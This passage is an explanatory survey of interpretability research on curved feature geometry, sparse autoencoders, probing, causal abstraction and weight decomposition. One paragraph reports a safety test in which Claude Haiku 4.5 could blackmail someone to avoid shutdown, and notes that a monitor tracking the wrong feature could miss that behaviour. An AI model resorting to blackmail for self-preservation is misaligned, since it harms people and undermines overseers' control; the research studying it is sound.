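Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't fill the gaps between days either. When a prompt divided an event between two days, the activation vectors stayed close to one day's ray and moved inwards, by 21–27% for an even split. A simple sum of a half-active Monday and a half-active Tuesday would point between the two rays, so this result also counts against that explanation. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the vectors for all seven days together, and seven distinct clusters remained after the researchers subtracted that shift.

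The weekday circle therefore seems to fail Olah's test. Days are a difficult case because a point between two of them has few uses in language. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes an easier case, in which a small model predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The model's vectors for the car's position form a curve. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly over the ground, while steering in a straight line produced garbled images or made the car jump to another place.

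### Counting characters in a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to represent the number of characters so far in a line, which has many more possible values than the weekday. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly.

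A model's average activation vectors for the number of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, formed a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a successful linear probe doesn't show that a feature is one-dimensional. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the model's error on line breaks and had little effect on other tokens. Changing the count represented in those dimensions also changed whether the model broke the line.

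The curve makes it easier to compare the count with the line's width. Attention heads compare two positions in the text by taking dot products. If the count and the width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 40 would give 1,600 on a line of 40 characters and 3,200 on a line of 80, so a high product wouldn't mean the line was full. If the count and the width are instead angles α and β on a circle, the dot product is cos(α − β), which is largest when the angles match. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so these heads respond most strongly shortly before the line is full. The output of one head doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the combined output of several heads with different offsets can.

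The additional dimensions make neighbouring counts easier to distinguish. If 150 counts were spaced evenly around a single circle, neighbouring counts would be only 2.4 degrees apart. A curve that twists through more dimensions can keep them further apart without making the vectors longer.

The model's dictionary describes the same curve with ten one-dimensional features. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and two are usually active at once. Together they reconstruct the curve closely, and Gurnee and colleagues consider the two descriptions equivalent. The comparison is much simpler to explain with the curve, because one rotation replaces many separate connections between count features and width features. However, the researchers first noticed the curve through the dictionary, and they could plot it only because they knew what the model was counting.

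### How sparse autoencoders divide up a curve

A sparse autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to reconstruct a circle centred on zero. Suppose it has four, pointing right, up, left and down. Reconstructing January, at (0.87, 0.50), then takes a total activation of 1.37, but a separate entry for January would take only 1. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with twelve separate entries, one for each month, just as it was lower with one entry for "red egg".

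In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curve. It captures the curve if one small group of entries, no larger than the dimension of the curve's subspace, can reconstruct every point. It shatters the curve if different entries cover different stretches and are rarely active together. Dilution is the intermediate case, where many overlapping entries are active at each point and no small group can reconstruct the whole curve.

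They tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoder shattered the shapes when it could use very few entries at a time, captured them best with about four, and diluted them with more. They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and examined curves for concepts such as colour, temperature and age. Adding entries kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions each curve occupied, which puts these dictionaries in the dilution regime. For calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

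When a sparse autoencoder splits a curve across many features, the labels for individual features can be misleading. Goodfire found a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split it across 23 features, and none of their automatic labels mentioned rhyme. One label was "Words beginning with or containing the prefix 'Port'".

Training runs may also disagree partly because they divide up curves differently. Two runs could cover the same circle with different sets of entries, much as the runs that Gerasimov and colleagues studied recovered the same plane but different directions within it.

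Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover multidimensional features afterwards by grouping the entries they had been split into. Grouping entries by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly. Looking for pairs that were active together either more often or less often than the other entries could explain worked better. This recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a previously unknown one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. They still consider the method a workaround, because entries that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

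### Looking for subspaces instead

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe a method that looks for subspaces from the start. A block-sparse featurizer divides its list of activations into blocks of equal size. In the simplest version, it calculates the length of each block,

‖z_b‖ = √(z_b1² + z_b2² + … + z_bg²)

keeps the few longest blocks and sets the rest to zero. The numbers inside a block can be negative, so a circle needs only one block of two numbers, and all twelve months cost the same.

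On artificial data made by summing curved shapes, this method recovered the shapes much better than a sparse autoencoder. This was expected, because the data had the structure the method assumes. The results on InceptionV1's curve detectors are more informative. A single block contained the full range of orientations, which individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features had each covered only in part. It also contained components that repeat every half turn, which explains why the responses of some families of curve neurons repeat at that interval.

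*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) measures how many dimensions each concept needs in DINOv3, a vision model. It uses a block's stable rank, which is the block's total squared activation divided by the squared activation along its strongest direction. A circle has a stable rank of 2, and a block that uses 16 dimensions equally has a stable rank of 16. The average across 32,000 blocks was between 2 and 4, and it stayed in that range even when each block had room for 16 dimensions. Older subspace methods required researchers to choose the dimension by hand.

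The upper end of this range is therefore not simply the size of the block. But stable rank doesn't count the dimensions a block uses. A block with one strong direction and 15 others that each have a tenth of that direction's squared activation has a stable rank of 2.5, although it uses all 16 dimensions.

The method itself may also produce the lower end of the range, because it limits the number of active blocks but not the number of dimensions used within them. If colour and shape often occur together, putting both in one block means that only one block has to be active instead of two. That block would be two-dimensional, but the test of Engels and colleagues would separate it into two features. Fel and colleagues point out that activations in a block rarely form a line and usually form a dense, connected cloud, but two independent features would also form such a cloud. Running the method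 on artificial data with only one-dimensional features would show how often it combines them. A sparse autoencoder has the opposite bias, because each of its entries can have only one dimension.

Fel and colleagues treat the figure of two to four dimensions as provisional, and they describe any method like theirs as a hypothesis about how representations are structured. Their method explained DINOv3's activations better than the alternatives they tried, with a shorter total description. They suggest that two to four dimensions is unsurprising for images of a three-dimensional world, in which case the figure might well be different for language models.

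### Circles from word statistics

A network may represent months in a circle simply because of how people write about them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In simple word embeddings, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict.

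Four seasons are enough to show the consequence. Suppose this measure is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors have exactly the right dot products:

| Season | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| Winter | (1, 1, 0) |
| Spring | (1, 0, 1) |
| Summer | (1, −1, 0) |
| Autumn | (1, 0, −1) |

The first number is the same for all four seasons, and the other two place them around a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that any such table leads to sines and cosines if its values depend only on distance around a cycle. For months, the theory predicts a large circle and smaller ones on which the months go round two or more times a year. The smaller circles produce ripples like those in the curve for character counts. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open, rippled curve instead. The predictions closely matched word embeddings trained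 on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a language model.

The months still formed a circle after the researchers removed all the statistics about months occurring together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and how often each month occurs with such words is enough to recover the order of the months. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the evidence for language models is the match between predicted and observed shapes.

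Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. In 371 Bach chorales, two chords occur near each other about as often if both are transposed or inverted. From this symmetry, the theory predicts the circle of fifths, and the predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the real ones. For stars and other celestial objects, it predicts functions on a sphere. Embeddings from four astronomy books matched the objects' true positions less closely, with an average similarity of 0.55.

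### Circles from twelve separate features

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* produces a circle of months without assuming a feature for the time of year. It uses the compressing network of Elhage and colleagues, with real text instead of random features. The input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage, so each month is a separate yes-or-no feature, and a passage can contain several months. When the network compressed this input to 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle. "Christmas" pointed the same way as "December", so either word helped the network recover the other.

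In this account, the circle is a by-product of having too few dimensions. A network given 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. On real text, the month circle also disappeared as the network grew, while Roman numerals stayed in an ordered arrangement at larger sizes.

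In both accounts the circle comes from the statistics of text, but they predict different effects of adding dimensions. Word embeddings have to reproduce the table of co-occurrences, so their circle remains however many dimensions they have. The compressing network only has to recover each word, so its circle disappears when it has enough dimensions. Language models are neither kind of model, so the theories alone don't settle which account applies to them.

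Correlations can't explain every circle, because networks trained on modular addition form circles even though all pairs of numbers are equally common. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, again without correlations between cities. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities they weren't fitted on, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinates left the network 93% accurate, and removing them reduced its accuracy to 22%. This map isn't a by-product of compression, though it is reducible if latitude and longitude vary independently.

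### Telling a curve from a by-product

One test is to compare models of different widths trained on the same text. If the month circle is a by-product of limited space, the months' directions should become closer to perpendicular as the models get wider, whereas a circle that represents the time of year should remain. The test is imperfect because a wider model may also learn more features and so have no more space for each one.

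Another test is to look for inputs that fill the curve and check that points between the known values have intermediate effects. The car's position does well on this test, while the weekday circle does badly. The test has to include early layers because smooth changes near the output can come from mixing the scores of a few words.

The best evidence that a curve is a single feature would be a later computation that depends on its shape. When an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates one counting curve onto another, the same weights compare counts across the whole range, which would be unlikely if the counts were unrelated features that happened to lie near each other. Llama 3.1 8B does its calendar arithmetic without rotating the month circle, so the evidence that the circle is a single feature is weaker. It could still be one if the model uses it for something other than addition. For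 the blocks in DINOv3, researchers would first have to rule out pairs of independent features, and then find out whether later layers use each block as a whole.

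## Information a network contains versus information it uses

When researchers say that a network represents a property, they may mean that the property is readable, causal or used. A property is readable if a probe can recover its value from the activations. It is causal if changing how the activations encode it changes the network's behaviour. It is used if later layers normally take its value from the activations and compute something with it. These claims are easy to confuse because some well-known examples, such as the board state in the Othello network, seem to satisfy all three. But a property can be readable even if nothing in the network depends on it, and an intervention can have the expected effect even if the network doesn't use the property.

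### What a successful probe shows

Even random weights can leave a property readable. In the imaginary fruit network, the lemon's vector is (2, 1) and the lime's is (2.4, −1.8), with yellowness 2 and 0. Suppose we add a layer with these randomly chosen weights:

R = [[1, 2], [3, −1]]

The lemon's vector becomes (4, 5) and the lime's (−1.2, 9). A probe with weights 3/7 and 0.4/7 gives 2 for the lemon and 0 for the lime, so it still recovers yellowness exactly, even though the new layer has learned nothing about colour. Almost any random square matrix has an inverse, so almost any such layer preserves whatever a probe could read from its input.

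A random ReLU layer can also make new properties readable by a linear probe. Four bits can take 16 values, and a yes-or-no property assigns an answer to each value, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such properties. With a few hundred random neurons, a linear probe can almost certainly recover any of them, including the parity of all four bits, even though the network has not been trained to use them.

If the activations identify each word, a powerful probe for nouns could also score well by memorising which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Since the labels follow no pattern, the probe has to memorise them. If this kind of probe scores 97% on nouns and 95% on random labels, the score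 on nouns is little evidence that the activations themselves separate nouns from other words. A simpler probe that scores 96% and 60% is better evidence.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) lists control tasks among several responses to the question of how complex a probe should be, and says that researchers never settled that question. Control tasks also don't solve the problem of random layers, because the yellowness really is in the activations there. Solving that problem requires a comparison with an untrained network. Even if a property is readable only after training, it could be a by-product of something else the network learned.

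### Two features for green

In its May 2026 research updates, Anthropic describes two features that look nearly identical but have different effects. Both belong to a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of auxiliary network used to build attribution graphs. They respond to the word "green", make green-related words more likely, and come from similar middle layers of a language model. Both were active when researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

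The two features differ in the later features they connect to. The feature that mattered for grass connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The model uses both features, but for different questions, and which question each is used for can't be determined from the texts that activate them.

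To test whether connections help predict a feature's effects, the researchers collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. The researchers asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. If the correct feature ranked r out of n, its normalised rank was (r − 1)/(n − 1), so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

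| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
| --- | --- |
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 is small, about a quarter of a place in a group of four. With only 10 groups, moving the right feature from last to first in a single group would change the average by about 0.1, more than the whole improvement. The researchers repeated the ranking with the candidates in different orders, but this doesn't make up for the small number of groups. The two green features therefore show that similar features can have different effects more convincingly than the ranking test shows that connections generally predict those effects.

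The same issue matters for safety tests. Anthropic's researchers examined several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, which it normally refuses to do. Only one of the features made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. It was also the only one whose connections suggested a role in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. A monitor that tracked one of the other features might detect conversations about desperation but miss the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

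### Input, intermediate and output features

Wattenberg and Viégas divide features into three groups: those that describe the input, such as "apple"; those that belong to intermediate processing, such as "food and hunger"; and output features, which describe what the network is about to do, such as "open mouth". One layer may contain all three, so a researcher who looks only at which inputs activate a feature may misunderstand its role.

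The best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for steering. Suppose a chatbot has an input feature for an angry message and an output feature for replying angrily. If angry messages usually get angry replies in the data, a probe trained to predict angry replies may find the input feature instead. Adding that feature's direction to the chatbot's activations might then make it apologise, because it treats the user as angry.

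Echo features, the copies of one property that a network may store in different slots, are another possible reason. Suppose a word's vector contains its own toxicity c and the previous word's toxicity p, in perpendicular directions, and the toxicity of the next word is

0.8c + 0.2p

A researcher trains a probe at the last word of each prompt, which is always a neutral word such as "the". At that word c is always 0, so the probe finds only the direction for p and predicts the toxicity of the next word perfectly. But in the middle of a toxic passage, where c and p are both 1, removing the probe's direction only reduces the toxicity of the next word from 1 to 0.8. Removing the direction for c, which the probe missed, would reduce it to 0.2. Several studies have found that the best directions for reading and steering differ, but Wattenberg and Viégas stress that this explanation is speculative.

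### Matching a network to an algorithm

We can know that a direction affects the output without knowing its role in the computation. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing a network with a proposed algorithm. If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change in the network, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory for interpretability, compares networks to the weather and the economy, which also have many interacting parts that scientists describe with fewer, larger variables.

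For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of items and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. For the input A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. For D, E, F, F, the first pair doesn't match. If we copy the first pair's result from this input into the algorithm's run on A, A, B, C, neither pair counts as a match, and the answer becomes yes.

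Researchers then do the same in the network. They run it on both inputs, take the part of the activations thought to store the result for the first pair, and copy it from one run to the other. If the answer changes to yes, the network passes this test. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The variable need not have its own neuron. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses a learned map to turn the activation vector into new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates between runs and then reverse the map. They train the map so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. A close match could therefore come from the map rather than from the network, especially if the map is complicated.

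### When every algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. Two of these are that different inputs never produce the same activation vector, and that every layer has some activation vector for each possible output. Roughly, each activation vector identifies its input, so the map can work like a lookup table and carry out the algorithm in place of the network. It can find the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and, after a swap, return an activation vector that makes the network give the right answer.

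They also found such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models with random weights 100% of the time, although these models can't do the task. It also closely matched the model with 410 million parameters throughout training, although that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

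Linear maps gave more sensible results, with scores that rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Testing on new inputs also helped, because even complicated maps scored poorly on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Some limit on the map is therefore necessary, but Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to decide how strict it should be, since a network might really store a variable nonlinearly.

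In language models, limiting the map to linear functions may not miss much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. It counts circular representations, such as those of the days of the week, as linear because they lie in a plane. But most searches have used linear methods, so we would expect them to have found few nonlinear representations even if these were common.

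Linear maps can still create false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. Suppose the activation vector is (number, gender), where number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and gender is −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−1, −2), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (−1, 2).

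A researcher now swaps only the part of the vector along the diagonal (1, 1). Copying it from the woman's sentence into the man's adds (2, 2), which gives (1, 0). The first number is now plural, so the model predicts "are". Copying it from the man's sentence into the woman's turns (−1, 2) into (−3, 0), and the model predicts "is". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb because the diagonal combines two otherwise unrelated directions. The sentences differ in the second number, but the swap also changes the first, which determines the verb.

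In this example the error is easy to catch, because without a swap the model predicts "is" for both sentences. But *Parasite Features* also reports finding such false matches in trained models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Representations that can be wrong

Philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is wrong about there being a fire, whereas the smoke itself isn't wrong about anything. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from Harding (2023). For activations to represent a property, they must carry information about it, the network must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

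Ayonrinde and Jaburi test for misrepresentation by copying activations from an input that has the property to one that doesn't. If the network is then more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property, the activations can misrepresent it. The Othello network passes a similar test. When researchers edit its activations to flip a disc, its predictions follow the altered board. The gender neuron carries information but fails the other conditions, because changing its activation has no effect.

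The condition is most useful when researchers say in advance what a mistake would look like. For the Othello network, a mistake would be a specific set of illegal moves. It is much harder to say what a model should do when a feature labelled "deception" is wrong, so a change in behaviour could support several interpretations.

### Structure in the data or in the network

Sparse autoencoders can fail to distinguish what a network contains from what it uses. Activations depend on the input as well as the weights, so a learned dictionary may include a pattern in the text that is present in the activations but has no role in the computation. In an extreme example, researchers found interpretable features in networks with random weights. Variance doesn't show which features the network uses, since a feature can vary a lot with little effect on the output.

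Transcoders can have a similar problem. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a large enough transcoder could simply memorise its training data. They also object that transcoders are usually much wider than the layers they replace, so they can perform computations the original layers couldn't.

Features found from activations can still be useful. Suppressing one of the green features changed the model's answer, so the model was using something along that direction. But such tests have to come after the decomposition, because the method that chose the features didn't consider how the original network uses them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative based on the reasoning that if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, researchers should look for them there.

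### Splitting the weights into pieces

Weight decomposition expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures the activation along one direction and outputs that amount along another. A piece is necessary for an input if removing it would change the network's output on that input. The aim is to find pieces such that only a few are necessary for each input.

The red eggs and blue cubes show how this can settle a question that activations leave open. Suppose red, blue, egg and cube again have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the next layer computes a weighted sum that measures redness. One piece that reads the red direction is enough. But the same weights are also the sum of two pieces that read

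½(red + egg − cube)
½(red − egg + cube)

These look like detectors for red eggs and red cubes. The table shows what each piece contributes.

| Object | Red piece | "Red egg" piece | "Red cube" piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red egg | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cube | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue egg | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Blue cube | 0 | −½ | ½ |

For red objects, both descriptions need one piece. For blue objects, the red piece is unnecessary, but the two object pieces cancel, so removing only one would change the result. The description with a single red piece is therefore better. If the next layer had a neuron that turned on only for red eggs, the method would instead favour a piece that reads red and egg together.

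*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind. It represented every piece as a full set of weights for the whole network, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method more efficient by splitting each matrix separately and training an auxiliary network to estimate which pieces are necessary for each input. Unlike standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition, it can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can in principle separate features in superposition.

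The pieces must add up to the original weights, but a decomposition could do this and still explain nothing about the network. It could have a separate piece for each text, with weights chosen to give the right output for that text. Keeping only the necessary piece would then reproduce every output. To prevent this, the method requires that the output stay the same when unnecessary pieces are removed in any combination, fully or partly. A decomposition with one piece per text fails this test because turning some of the other texts' pieces back on would make the output wrong. Testing every combination is impossible, so the 2025 method tried random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the combinations that change the output most.

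### Results from a small language model

In work Goodfire published online in May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into up to 38,912 pieces, of which the model used about 10,000. On average, 205 were necessary at each token. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold in a separate test, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, the number of active features grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This suggests that weight decomposition largely avoids feature splitting, which makes the features in a dictionary depend on its size.

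The pieces also describe attention, which attribution graphs based on transcoders usually hold fixed. For example, one pair of pieces makes tokens attend to the text just before them. Removing one piece of the pair greatly reduced this attention. That piece's effect was spread over several attention heads, so studying each head separately would have shown only part of the mechanism.

The decomposition is far from exact, however. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces marked as necessary, the prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after only 8–12% of its training compute. The search could also still find damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces. The difference from the original predictions, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think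 complete robustness is desirable, because a search can add up tiny amounts of interference that hardly matter in practice, but they expect much more robustness is possible.

When each method was trained in its usual way, weight decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. But it was trained directly to preserve those predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn to match the activations of each layer. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, weight decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, although it still did better on objectives it hadn't been trained on. A language model rated the two kinds of parts about equally coherent, based on the texts that activated them.

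As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece so that the model would complete the start of an emoticon, such as ":", with "o" to make a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. They had also chosen a behaviour that seemed to have its own pieces, so other edits could be harder.

The method still relies on assumptions about what counts as a simple piece, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a computation is. Some mechanisms need several pieces, which researchers then have to group. The paper's graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the full calculation, so Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider the model fully explained.

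Weight decomposition also depends on the data. The auxiliary network learns from examples which pieces are necessary, so it may miss a mechanism that none of those examples trigger. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses this dependence to find only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computing power. But whatever examples researchers choose, the pieces must add up to the network's actual weights, a constraint that autoencoders trained on activations don't have.
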